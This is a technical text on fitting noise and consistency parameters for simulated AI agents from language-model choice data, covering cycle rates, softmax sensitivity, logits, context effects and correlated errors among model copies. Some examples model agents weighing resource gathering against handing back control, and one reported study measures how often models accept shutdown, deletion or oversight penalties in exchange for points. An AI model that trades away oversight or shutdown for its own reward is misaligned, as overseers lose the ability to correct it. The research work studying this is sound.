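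This counts against an agent with one utility function and one λ, but it is weaker evidence against the Thurstonian fit of Mazeika and colleagues, which gives each outcome its own noise. Suppose R and F have mean utilities of 2 and 1, each with σ = 0.5, while H has a mean of 0 and σ = 4. The agent then chooses R over F 92% of the time but R over H only 69% of the time, although its mean utilities never change. But some of the violations were majority cycles, which no fixed set of means can produce. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

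Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own noise. For many models, the mixture predicted held-out pairs better than one noisy ranking did, mainly on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. There was little or no gain on jokes and cities. On factual questions, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. An agent with the same noise on every option would not reproduce such errors.

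These results are compatible with the 13 passes out of 60 on moral principles. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly, and Wasson and colleagues tested for an exact fit.

A modeller who adopts a mixture must also decide how long an agent keeps each ranking. Suppose an agent is equally likely to hold the rankings R-F-H, F-H-R and H-R-F, which give the same percentages as Jim's adviser. Its chance of handing back control at least once in ten rounds is 98% if it draws a new ranking every round, but 33% if it keeps one ranking throughout. The modeller can't tell which is right from answers to isolated questions, and would need repeated choices from within the same conversation or task.

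### Why a low cycle rate can be cheap

In a cycle of three options, each option wins once and loses once. A triple therefore cannot form a cycle if one option always wins or always loses. For example, a model comparing a kayak, a horse and an asteroid strike will never produce a cycle if it always rejects the asteroid strike, even if it chooses at random between the kayak and the horse. Most triples from a varied list contain an easy comparison of this kind.

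Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples at random from their comparisons of 500 outcomes and found cycle rates below 1% for the largest models. That is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, but a crude agent could nearly match the models. An agent that sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal grades, always prefers the higher grade and guesses within a grade would have a cycle rate of about 1%, because three random outcomes share a grade about 4% of the time and a quarter of those triples form a cycle.

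This agent would also come close to GPT-4o on the other measures from the same study. Utilities fitted to its choices would predict about 90% of random held-out pairs, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. On an average pair, about 92% of its answers would go to the favoured outcome, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may well make finer distinctions than this agent, but these three figures do not establish that. The difference can matter in a simulation, because an agent with only five grades would have to guess between two similar ways of finishing a task.

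Published cycle rates are higher where the options are more alike. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged long answers to the same question, and the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The study classes some triples without a cycle as untestable. Excluding them from the total would raise the rates, so the contrast with 1% is only approximate.

A study's choice of triples can also exclude hard cases. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models pick one of two questions and then answer it. The two questions always came from different categories, such as explaining a concept and giving relationship advice, and the models had strong preferences between categories. The study's cycle rate therefore doesn't cover triples of similar questions.

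The cycle rate includes position bias, because Wang and colleagues calculated it from the observed choices and randomized which question came first. A model that always picked the first option would therefore have a cycle rate of 25%, the same as a model that chose at random. Wang and colleagues argue that such choices are incoherent whatever their cause. But a modeller who sets the agent's noise from this cycle rate and also gives it a separate position bias would count the bias twice.

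### What to ask of a published rate

A modeller needs to know whether a cycle rate describes single answers or majority choices, and how many answers each majority is based on. For the softmax agent in the table above, the rate falls from 13% with one answer per pair to 6% with three and 0.3% with eleven. For Jim's adviser, it rises from 33% to 42% and then 68%. The guesser stays at 25%, because the majority of an odd number of coin flips is itself a coin flip. By asking about each pair repeatedly, a modeller can therefore distinguish noise around one ranking from a genuine majority cycle, which is impossible with a single answer per pair.

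Transitivity scores depend on the size of the groups tested, so that needs checking too. Liu and colleagues report that 95.1% of Mistral 7B's five-item groups had no cycle when the model compared summaries. Random guessing would leave about 12% of such groups without a cycle. A group of five contains ten triples, of which at most five can be cycles, so if every pair was compared, between about 0.5% and 2.5% of the model's triples were cycles.

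The triples should resemble the choices the simulated agent will face, and the modeller needs to know how the researchers selected them. Mazeika and colleagues favoured close comparisons when choosing pairs, so the selection of triples could matter a good deal. However, the appendix they cite for the procedure does not describe it. Even with the right triples, the number of cycles is a poor measure of how far a model is from a consistent ranking. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues with 102 ranked options, one reversed preference creates 100 cycles if it is between the top and bottom options, but only one cycle if it is between two options with a single option between them.

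The most useful data a study can publish are the number of times the model chose each option in every pair, separately for each presentation order. A modeller can use these counts to recalculate the cycle rate for relevant triples, then ask the simulated agent the same questions, with the same number of repeats, and check whether its cycle rate matches.

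## From cycle rates to a noise parameter

Studies of transitivity usually report a cycle rate, but a simulated agent needs a choice sensitivity λ. A short formula converts one into the other if the agent has a single fixed ranking and its answers vary only through independent random noise. Language models often violate both conditions, so the formula is better for working out what a cycle rate would imply than for setting λ directly.

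### The formula and its inverse

Suppose the utilities of gathering resources (R), finishing the task (F) and handing back control (H) are spaced d apart, and the agent chooses by softmax. Let p be the chance that it picks the better of two neighbours (R over F, or F over H), and q the chance that it picks R over H:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)), q = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λd))

The formula for the cycle rate on single samples then becomes

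c = p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)²q

The two terms are equal. The odds of a correct answer are exp(λd) for neighbours and exp(2λd) for the extremes, so one mistake about the extremes is as likely as two mistakes about neighbours. This also holds when the gaps differ. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this property, the "product rule", to work by Luce and Suppes in 1965.

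Solving for λd gives

λd = arccosh((√(1 + 2/c) − 1) / 2)

| Cycle rate | λd | Neighbours reversed | Extremes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 36% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.19 | 23% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 1.65 | 16% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 2.57 | 7.1% | 0.58% |
| 0.1% | 3.78 | 2.2% | 0.05% |

An agent with a cycle rate of 1% still reverses neighbouring options about 7% of the time. A single reversal of neighbours does not produce a cycle, because choosing F over R, R over H and F over H is a different ranking. At low cycle rates, the chance of reversing neighbours is roughly √(c/2), where c is the cycle rate, so reducing the cycle rate a hundredfold reduces these errors only tenfold.

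The remaining noise can matter in a long simulation. When all three options are available, the agent with a 1% cycle rate picks H in about 0.54% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, it has a 42% chance of handing back control at least once.

### Different agents with the same cycle rate

Like other choice data, the cycle rate identifies only the product of λ and the scale of the utilities, here λd. To find λ, the modeller has to get d from another source, in the simulation's units.

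Real utilities are also rarely evenly spaced. For unequal gaps, the cycle rate is 2 × P(R over F) × P(F over H) × P(H over R). If H stays as far below R as in the 1% example, but F moves up until it is as good as R, the agent chooses between R and F at random, yet its cycle rate falls to 0.58%. A modeller who assumed even spacing would conclude from that rate that the agent reverses neighbours only 5% of the time.

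Averaging over many triples causes a similar problem. If λd is 1 in half of the triples and 5 in the other half, the average cycle rate is 6.4%, and the formula converts this to λd = 1.5, although the true average is 3. An agent with λd = 1.5 reverses neighbours 18% of the time. The true rates are 27% when λd is 1 and 0.7% when λd is 5, so the simulated agent would make too few reversals on hard choices and far too many on easy ones.

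The cycle rate also depends on the number of options. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can LLMs Rank?* that if options are evenly spaced and λd stays fixed, the cycle rate falls roughly with the inverse square of the number of options, because most triples in a long list contain options that are far apart. With λd = 1, which makes neighbouring options equally hard to tell apart whatever the length of the list, the rate is 13% for three options, 2.2% for ten and 0.1% for fifty.

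Pokharel and colleagues contrast this with data from three small language models, which compared people in need of housing and emergency patients. As the number of cases grew, the models' cycle rate stayed about the same. But the researchers sampled the shorter lists at random from the full ones, so a random triple from a shorter list is also a random triple from the full list. The expected rate would have stayed the same under any noise model, so this result is not evidence against softmax.

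The noise may also take a form other than softmax. Suppose an agent ranks the options perfectly but gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, however far apart they are. Its cycle rate is about 1%, the same as the softmax agent's. But it chooses F over R in 1% of comparisons, compared with 7% for the softmax agent, and H over R in 1%, compared with 0.58%. We can therefore tell the two agents apart by their choice shares for each pair.

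### Fitting the choice shares

A better method is therefore to fit λ to all the pairwise choices and keep the cycle rate as a check. Let n(i,j) be the number of times the model chose i over j. The modeller looks for the λ that maximizes

Σ n(i,j) × ln[1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U(i) − U(j))))]

where the sum includes both n(i,j) and n(j,i) for every pair. If the utilities are already known, λ is the only unknown. Otherwise the modeller fits them at the same time and fixes the unit, for instance by setting U(R) − U(F) to 1.

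Estimating λ from the individual answers instead of the cycle rate also makes better use of the data. Suppose researchers ask about each pair of R, F and H 100 times and group the 300 answers into 100 triples. If the true cycle rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that they see no cycles, which would imply an infinite λ. The same answers would contain about 14 reversals of neighbouring options, enough for a usable estimate.

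To check the fitted agent, the modeller simulates it on the same pairs, with the same number of answers, and counts its cycles. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for film preferences, comparing each language model's cycle rate with those of a coin-flipper and a simulated chooser with the model's fitted utilities. If the language model's rate is well above the simulated chooser's, independent noise around one ranking does not explain the cycles.

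A further check uses the direction of the cycles. Under softmax, the choice shares for two of three pairs determine the share for the third, and *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures how far the third deviates in log-odds. For example, Jim's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library with odds of 2 to 1, and the library over the coffee shop with the same odds. Softmax would then give odds of 4 to 1 for the alumni centre over the coffee shop, but the adviser's odds are 1 to 2, a shift of −2.1 in log-odds. Equivalently, this cycle is eight times as common as its reverse.

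Checking every triple would be slow with many options. *The Bradley–Terry condition is L1–testable* (2016) proves that softmax approximately fits all the pairs if the two directions are about equally likely in every triple containing one chosen option. For 500 options, this reduces the number of triples to check from 20.7 million to about 124,000.

An agent's cycles can run mostly in one direction even if its preferences are not circular. Jim's adviser has a coherent ranking every day, and the agent that errs 1% of the time on every pair has one permanent ranking, yet almost all of its cycles run in one direction.

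### Token sampling as a random utility model

The source of the noise is easiest to see when a language model answers with a single token, the unit of text that it produces at each step. The model computes a score u, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program then applies softmax, with 1/τ in place of λ:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this procedure is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as the fixed parts of the utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. Drawing a token from these probabilities is equivalent to computing

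u(i) + τε(i)

for every token and picking the highest total, if each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

The proof starts by holding ε(i) fixed, so the chance that every other token has a lower total is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Averaging this product over all values of ε(i) gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ). This is the sampling formula.

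The equivalence holds for any program that samples in this way, even if its logits are nonsense. The logits for one prompt always rank the tokens, but logits from separate prompts need not fit a single ranking of outcomes. Buchanan and Foster's own consistency tests give mixed results on whether they do.

The proof doesn't decide between softmax and the Thurstonian model for a simulation either. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some gap between two logits. Softmax with fixed utilities also requires the gaps to add up, so that the logit gap between R and H equals the gap between R and F plus the gap between F and H. Logits make this easy to test, even for rare choices, because a researcher can read a probability of 0.02% from a single run of the model. Measuring it from sampled answers would take many thousands of them.

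### Two ways to estimate the scale

Buchanan and Foster used investment choices to link logits to utilities. In one example, a model chooses between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. They assume the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. One unit of V is worth one percentage point of return. They also assume that the logit of an option is κV plus a constant shared by all the options on the menu. The scale κ converts utility into logits, and the choice sensitivity is λ = κ/τ.

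For seven models with public weights, the researchers read the logits directly. They presented 680 pairs of portfolios in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps, which cancels any constant bonus for the option labelled A. They then linearly regressed the resulting gaps on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ² to obtain κ and β. Temperature does not affect these estimates because the researchers recorded the logits before sampling.

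For five proprietary models, they had only sampled answers to work with. They presented 400 pairs in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a logistic regression to the choices. The regression identifies β and the ratio κ/τ. Because they had set the temperature τ to 1, they could also recover κ. If the temperature had been unknown, they could not have separated κ from τ.

The last column of the table gives the result of applying the cycle-rate formula to three options spaced five units apart, at a temperature of 1.

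| Model | Source of estimate | κ | Implied cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.039 | 24% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.098 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.162 | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.249 | 9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Answers | 0.284 | 7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.311 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | Answers | 0.381 | 3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Answers | 0.393 | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Answers | 0.488 | 1% |
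| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.632 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Answers | 1.044 | 0.006% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 1.482 | Below 0.001% |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 40, so a single default value of λ for "a language model" would be hard to defend. Comparing estimates from logits with estimates from answers also needs care, because a wrong utility function affects them differently. In the regression on logits, the resulting error appears as scatter around the fitted line, but the regression on answers treats it as noise, which tends to lower κ.

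The logit method recovers a known scale when the assumed utility function is right. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have that utility function and a κ of 1, 2 or 4, and their estimates of κ were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

For the ordinary models, κ depended on which portfolios the researchers chose. They had selected pairs that differed widely, to make the regression more precise. With randomly selected pairs, κ was 7% to 47% higher. One possible reason is that logit gaps grow less than proportionally with the difference in utility. If so, a λ fitted to large differences would make a simulated agent too noisy when the options are close.

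The units matter here as much as they do for cycle rates. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a λ of about 6.7 for GPT-4 in a game about forming teams, far above the 0.381 for GPT-4o. But the payoffs in that game are small fractions. In one example, an agent gets about 0.10 in a team of two and 0.02 in a team of three. With λ = 6.7, it would choose the better team only 63% of the time.

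### Temperature as a simulation setting

Once κ is known, the modeller can set τ to the temperature the deployed system uses. With GPT-4o's κ and options spaced five units apart, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the implied cycle rate from 3.3% to 0.09%, even though the preferences are the same. A published cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. A choice model fitted to such answers can still give a finite λ, but its meaning is different. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a logit model to temperature-zero answers and explains that the random part then stands for unobserved differences between dilemmas. If a simulated agent redrew this noise every round, it would change its answer to a question that the real model always answers the same way.

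The rule λ = κ/τ is exact only for one-token answers. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the final choice depends on the reasoning sampled. Reasoning raised the estimate of κ from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.311 to 0.608 for Qwen 3 8B, but barely changed it for Gemma 2. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) therefore treats choice sensitivity and sampling temperature as separate quantities and examines how one responds to the other. For a reasoning model, it is safest to measure λ at the same temperature and reasoning settings as the system being simulated.

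### Three sources of cycles

Sampling noise is only one reason why a language model's choices may form a cycle:

- *Sampling noise*: the logits stay the same, but the sampling program draws different tokens.
- *Shifts between contexts*: the model follows a coherent ranking in each context, but the ranking changes with the wording, the option order or the conversation.
- *Circular preferences*: in one fixed context, the model chooses R over F, F over H and H over R, each more than half the time.

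Taking the majority of many answers removes only the sampling noise, so it makes circular preferences more visible. If researchers ask about R and F in one wording, F and H in another, and R and H in a third, the majorities can form a cycle that more repeats won't remove. Pooling the wordings doesn't reliably fix this, because the majority can be circular even when every context has a coherent ranking, as with Jim's adviser.

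To separate the sources of cycles, researchers can first measure sampling noise by repeating identical prompts or reading the logits. They can then vary the wording and option order, and fit a ranking within each context. Any majority cycles that remain within a single context may reflect circular preferences. A money pump can also test whether the model will make a series of trades that follows the cycle.

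Even with a fixed prompt, the sources of inconsistency can be hard to tell apart. Chawla and colleagues attribute the excess inconsistency in their data to a mixture of rankings, but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

The mixture is only a convenient description if the model answers with one token, because an identical prompt gives the same logits every time and no hidden ranking can change between answers. If the model reasons first, the ranking could actually differ between runs, because the reasoning is part of the context. One sampled chain of reasoning might stress fairness, and another the number of people harmed.

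The study by Pokharel and colleagues also suggests that a single noise parameter is too simple. Besides counting cycles, they built a complete ranking from each of two separate samples of a model's comparisons and checked how well the two agreed. Under their evenly spaced softmax model, for a list of a given length, fewer cycles go with more stable rankings. In the real data, Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four, despite having the most cycles on three of them.

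### What goes wrong when everything is independent noise

If a modeller ignored these distinctions and lowered λ until the simulated cycle rate matched the measured one, the agent's cycles would have the wrong causes, and its other behaviour could differ greatly from the language model's.

Errors from a shared context don't cancel out the way independent errors tend to. Suppose five copies of a model vote on whether to shut down a faulty system, and each copy votes wrongly 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of votes. If all five copies have the same instructions, and those instructions make every copy vote wrongly in the same 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in 10% of votes. A simulation with independent noise would therefore underestimate this safeguard's error rate by more than a factor of ten.

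Circular preferences cause a different error. Suppose a model is perfectly consistent on 95% of triples, but on the other 5% it makes each of the three choices that form a cycle with 90% probability. The overall cycle rate is 3.6%, which the formula converts to λd = 1.84. The simulated agent would reverse neighbouring options 14% of the time on every triple, including those where the real model never errs. It would also be too hard to exploit. A trader trying to lead it round a given cycle would succeed less than 2% of the time, compared with 73% for a trader who found one of the real model's circular triples.

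The simulation would also mispredict the effect of temperature. If all cycles came from sampling noise, setting the temperature to zero would remove them and turn the system into a fixed-objective agent. But circular preferences and shifts between contexts would remain.

Each source therefore needs its own rule in the simulation. The agent can draw new sampling noise for every choice, with λ = κ/τ when the model answers in one token. A context shift should last as long as the context, and agents with the same context should share it. For a circular preference, the modeller can add a fixed shift, like the one measured in the baseball study, to the log-odds of the pairs involved.

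## Errors that depend on wording, position and menu

Many inconsistencies in language models' choices are context effects, which shift a model's answers in the same direction whenever a particular wording, option order or menu appears. To simulate these shifts, a modeller needs to know how large they are and to what extent copies of a model share them.

### Six consistency tests

The investment choices that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate κ also let them test twelve models for consistency. Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 to 1 on six tests:

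| Test | What earns a perfect score | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model puts all its probability on the labels on offer, such as A and B | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for every model |
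| Transitivity | If it favours X over Y and Y over Z, it also favours X over Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It splits its probability evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Random guessing would score 0.5, because the test counts only triples in which the model has preferred A to B and B to C, leaving only the choice between A and C. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both option orders before scoring, so these scores measure transitivity after position bias has been removed.

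The models did much worse on the last two tests. The best reflexivity score, 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a 58–42 split between identical portfolios. GPT-4o scored 0.009, so it chose the same label almost every time. The score for irrelevant alternatives is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in log-odds when the worse option is added to the menu. A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of 1.2, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of 15.

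A model that guessed at random would get a perfect score on both tests. That may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest κ, came first on both.

### When position decides the answer

Six of the seven open-weight models favoured the first option on the menus that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate κ. Dividing the position effect, in log-odds, by κ converts it into utility. For Qwen 3 14B, being first was worth 2.2 percentage points of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was much smaller in log-odds but worth 4.5 points, because this model responds weakly to returns.

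Position matters most when the options are close in value. Across the seven models, it never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios of equal estimated utility. The 14% figure is evidence against Buchanan and Foster's argument that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios.

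The bonus for the first option varies between menus, although a fixed bonus would produce roughly this pattern. Qwen 3 14B's reflexivity score implies a log-odds gap of about 7.7 between identical portfolios, compared with an average position effect of 1.4 on the estimation menus. Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second when the researchers selected menus at random. The modeller should therefore measure position bias on menus like those in the simulation.

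When models were asked to reason before answering, the bias grew in three of the four tested and changed direction in the fourth.

### Cues in the surrounding text

Newer models are also sensitive to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. A sentence before the question presented the purchase either as a pleasure or as a practical matter. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure. Neither larger model size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

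It is sensible to choose the premium version more often for a user who wants a treat, since that user probably cares more about quality. The effect of payment method is harder to justify. Models chose the premium version 36% more often when the buyer was paying with a gift card than from a checking account, although the buyer could keep any unspent balance in both cases.

Earlier parts of a conversation can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues put eight example purchases of other products before a neutral question, without showing which version anyone had chosen. The premium share rose from 49% when all eight examples were practical to 74% when all were pleasurable.

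### Risk aversion by default and by training

All twelve models in the investment study were risk averse by default. The risk-aversion parameter β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Under Buchanan and Foster's utility function, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is better than a safer one with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% if β is below 0.0046. Qwen therefore prefers the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one, but their values of κ imply that they would choose the portfolio they prefer only 60% and 64% of the time, respectively.

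Buchanan and Foster also estimated β with two other wordings of the question. The table shows the estimates for two models and the implied probability of choosing the riskier portfolio.

| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B: β | Llama: riskier portfolio | Gemma 4 31B: β | Gemma: riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0091 | 46% | 0.0045 | 55% |
| Compact list | 0.0002 | 52% | 0.0044 | 55% |
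| Neutral synonyms | 0.0058 | 49% | 0.0050 | 39% |

Llama's β varies by a factor of 60, but its choices hardly change because it is close to guessing with every wording. Gemma 4's β is nearly constant, yet its choices shift by 16 percentage points. Context effects are therefore better measured in choice shares or log-odds than in a parameter such as β.

Developers can also deliberately change a model's attitude to risk. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B to have a known κ, they also aimed for a β of 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On menus outside the training data, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. An earlier form of the training that focused on matching utility gaps also reached 0.0045, but that model scored only 0.587 on irrelevant alternatives. Adding penalties for position and menu effects raised the score to 0.800. So a model can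 have the intended objective and still be sensitive to the menu. A calibration may also no longer hold after further training.

### Trade-offs about shutdown, deletion and oversight

Simulations of alignment failure usually concern outcomes other than investment returns. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) studied some of these with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, restricted capabilities or less computing power. In a sixth, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times at each level.

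This gave 48 combinations of model and outcome. In 23 of them (47.9%), the stakes had a statistically significant effect on how often the model picked 3. Mikaelson and colleagues judged only five combinations (10.4%) coherent, three of them about deletion. To count as coherent, a model had to respond fairly strongly to rising stakes, and its response could never change direction.

This standard excludes some agents that have a utility function. A fixed-objective agent that values only points would pick 3 at every level, and the study would classify it as making no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same answer at every severity of shutdown, which is consistent with this kind of agent.

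The standard is also hard for a noisy agent to meet. In the curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers about oversight, the probability of picking 3 falls smoothly from 98% to 18% as severity rises. A softmax agent with exactly this curve would usually fail, because with only 50 answers per level, the share of 3s would probably rise by chance from one level to the next at least once.

The switching points, the severities at which a model picks 3 half the time, are more useful for calibration. At these severities, the drawback roughly cancels the benefit of the extra points. For oversight, the switching points were 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.3 for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the main experiment used only one wording per outcome, and the prompt stated that the model's goal was to maximize points. A modeller would need to repeat the questions in other wordings before using these numbers.

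### Generosity that depends on the role

A change of role can move a model's choices from one extreme to the other. In a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had open-weight models play the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share p of a sum of money, and Player B cannot punish a low offer. The researchers fitted the utility function

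v(p) = (1 − p) − g × max(1 − 2p, 0) − e × max(2p − 1, 0)

where g is Player A's aversion to getting more than Player B, and e is the aversion to getting less. Apart from noise, Player A keeps everything if g is below 0.5 and offers half if g is above 0.5. The estimate was above 0.5 for eight of the nine models with a fit, whereas the average that the study cites for human players is below it. A tenth model, Gemma 3, always offered nothing, so the researchers could not fit its parameters.

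Some models made very different offers in different roles. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended about 6% when it advised Player A, but offered about 51% when it played Player A. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 1% and about 45%. Cook and colleagues also presented the game as a currency trade, with p as a discount for an institutional buyer, and offers generally moved towards zero.

These effects partly reflect real differences between the situations, since an adviser should serve the client and few people would think it unfair to refuse a financial institution a discount. But a modeller still has to measure g in the role the simulated agent will have. Fictional personas mattered much less than roles, and explained under 6% of the variation in offers for every model except Gemma 3.

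### A separate term for context

A simulation can include context effects by letting the utility of an option o depend on the context c:

U(o, c) = μ(o) + b(o, c) + noise

μ(o) is the option's average utility, and b(o, c) is the shift in that context. The program draws b once per context and draws new noise for every choice. If the simulation specifies the order of the options, the modeller can use the measured position effect instead of a random draw. The menu is part of the context, so adding a worse third option can change b for the other two.

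To estimate the spread of b, the modeller writes several versions of a question that describe the same outcomes, asks each version many times, and converts the choice shares into log-odds. Suppose a model chooses between finishing its task (F) and handing back control (H). Asked 100 times with each of five wordings, it picks F 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. The log-odds average 1.56 and have a variance of 1.05.

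Part of this variance is sampling error, which is about 1 / (np(1 − p)) for each wording, where n is the number of answers and p is the share of answers for F. Sampling error averages 0.09 here, so the variance due to wording is about 0.95, a standard deviation of 0.98. With only 20 answers per wording, sampling error would add about 0.47 to the variance. A modeller who can read the logits does not need this correction.

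The 0.98 is the standard deviation, in log-odds, of the difference between two shifts. If the shifts for F and H are independent and equally variable, each has a standard deviation of 0.98/√2, or 0.69. The modeller divides this by λ to convert it to utility units. Five wordings give only a rough estimate, and the true spread could easily be twice as large, so adding wordings would improve the estimate more than adding answers to the same five.

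If the shifts are normally distributed, the model will favour H over F in about 6% of contexts.

### Many copies of one model

In the earlier example of five copies voting on a shutdown, a shared context made the majority wrong more than ten times as often as independent errors would have. The gap grows with the number of copies. If each of 101 copies errs independently 7% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is about 7 × 10⁻³². If the errors come entirely from a shared context, the chance is still 7%. The wrong decision is then unanimous, so a safeguard that looks for disagreement would miss it.

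Real systems may fall between these extremes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a voting model in which a shared failure sometimes raises every voter's error rate. For example, if each copy errs 90% of the time in 5% of contexts and 2.6% of the time in the rest, its overall error rate is still 7%, but a majority of 101 copies would be wrong about 5% of the time.

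Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for errors with a continuous shared component. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is one voter's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the underlying scores that determine the votes. For copies with 93% accuracy, this gives:

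| ρ | Error rate of a very large majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.35% |
| 0.6 | 2.8% |
| 0.84 | 5.4% |
| 1 | 7% |

Li and Hai measured these correlations for 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truthfulness of answers. Repeated samples from the same model had an average correlation of 0.84 and a median of 1.00, so a vote among three samples barely helped. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

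Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the question and a part that varies between answers, much like b and the noise. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. When copies of a model debated, their disagreement fell by 93% but the shared error remained.

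These tasks have right answers, and copies may share an error under any wording because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The correlations are therefore a reason not to assume that copies err independently, but they are not values to use in a simulation of preferences. That simulation needs the spread of b measured from questions about the simulated options.

Giving each copy a different prompt would make their draws of b more independent, but would not correct an error in μ, which all the copies share. Even with different prompts, the copies may still tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested whether assigning voters different reasoning strategies would make their mistakes less alike in competition mathematics, and found that it did not. A simulation should therefore give copies independent context shifts only if tests show that their prompts produce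 them.

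## Money pumps and Dutch books as calibration data

The consistency tests covered so far use separate questions, but a simulated agent makes a sequence of choices, each of which can change what it holds and what it can afford. Money pumps and Dutch books measure inconsistency in that setting as a sum of money. In principle, a modeller could adjust an agent until it loses as much as the language model does. But most published figures give what a trader could have taken from a model, not what the model actually lost.

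### A money pump, trade by trade

Suppose an AI agent has scheduled one of three actions for its next round: gathering resources (R), finishing its task (F) or handing back control (H). A trader offers to change the scheduled action for a small fee. The agent prefers F to H, R to F and H to R, so its preferences are circular.

1. The agent starts with H. The trader offers F instead, and the agent pays one cent.
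2. The trader offers R instead of F, and the agent pays a second cent.
3. The trader offers H instead of R, and the agent pays a third cent.

The agent is back where it started with three cents less, and the trader can begin again.

An agent with the same preferences can avoid this by looking ahead. Suppose it knows that it will get these three offers and no others. If it accepts R in the second trade, it will pay for H in the third, and so end up with H and less money instead of F. The agent prefers F, so it declines the second trade, having paid one cent for something it prefers to H.

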